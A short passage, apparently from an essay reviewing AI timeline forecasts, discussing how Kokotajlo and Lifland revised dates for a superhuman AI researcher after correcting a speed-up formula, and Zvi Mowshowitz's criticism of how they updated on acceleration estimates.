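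The group's dates moved later mostly because it corrected its model. It had found real mistakes, such as the error in its speed-up formula, so it was learning even though the corrected dates now look too late. Kokotajlo overcorrected in December 2025 when he overruled his intuition that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticised forecasters for updating too late and for being too sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability graph. The first criticism is stronger for the year as a whole, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report. The second applies to November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years, mainly because of an assessment of the acceleration at one company, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If later measurements put it near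 1.4x, he should move part of the way back.
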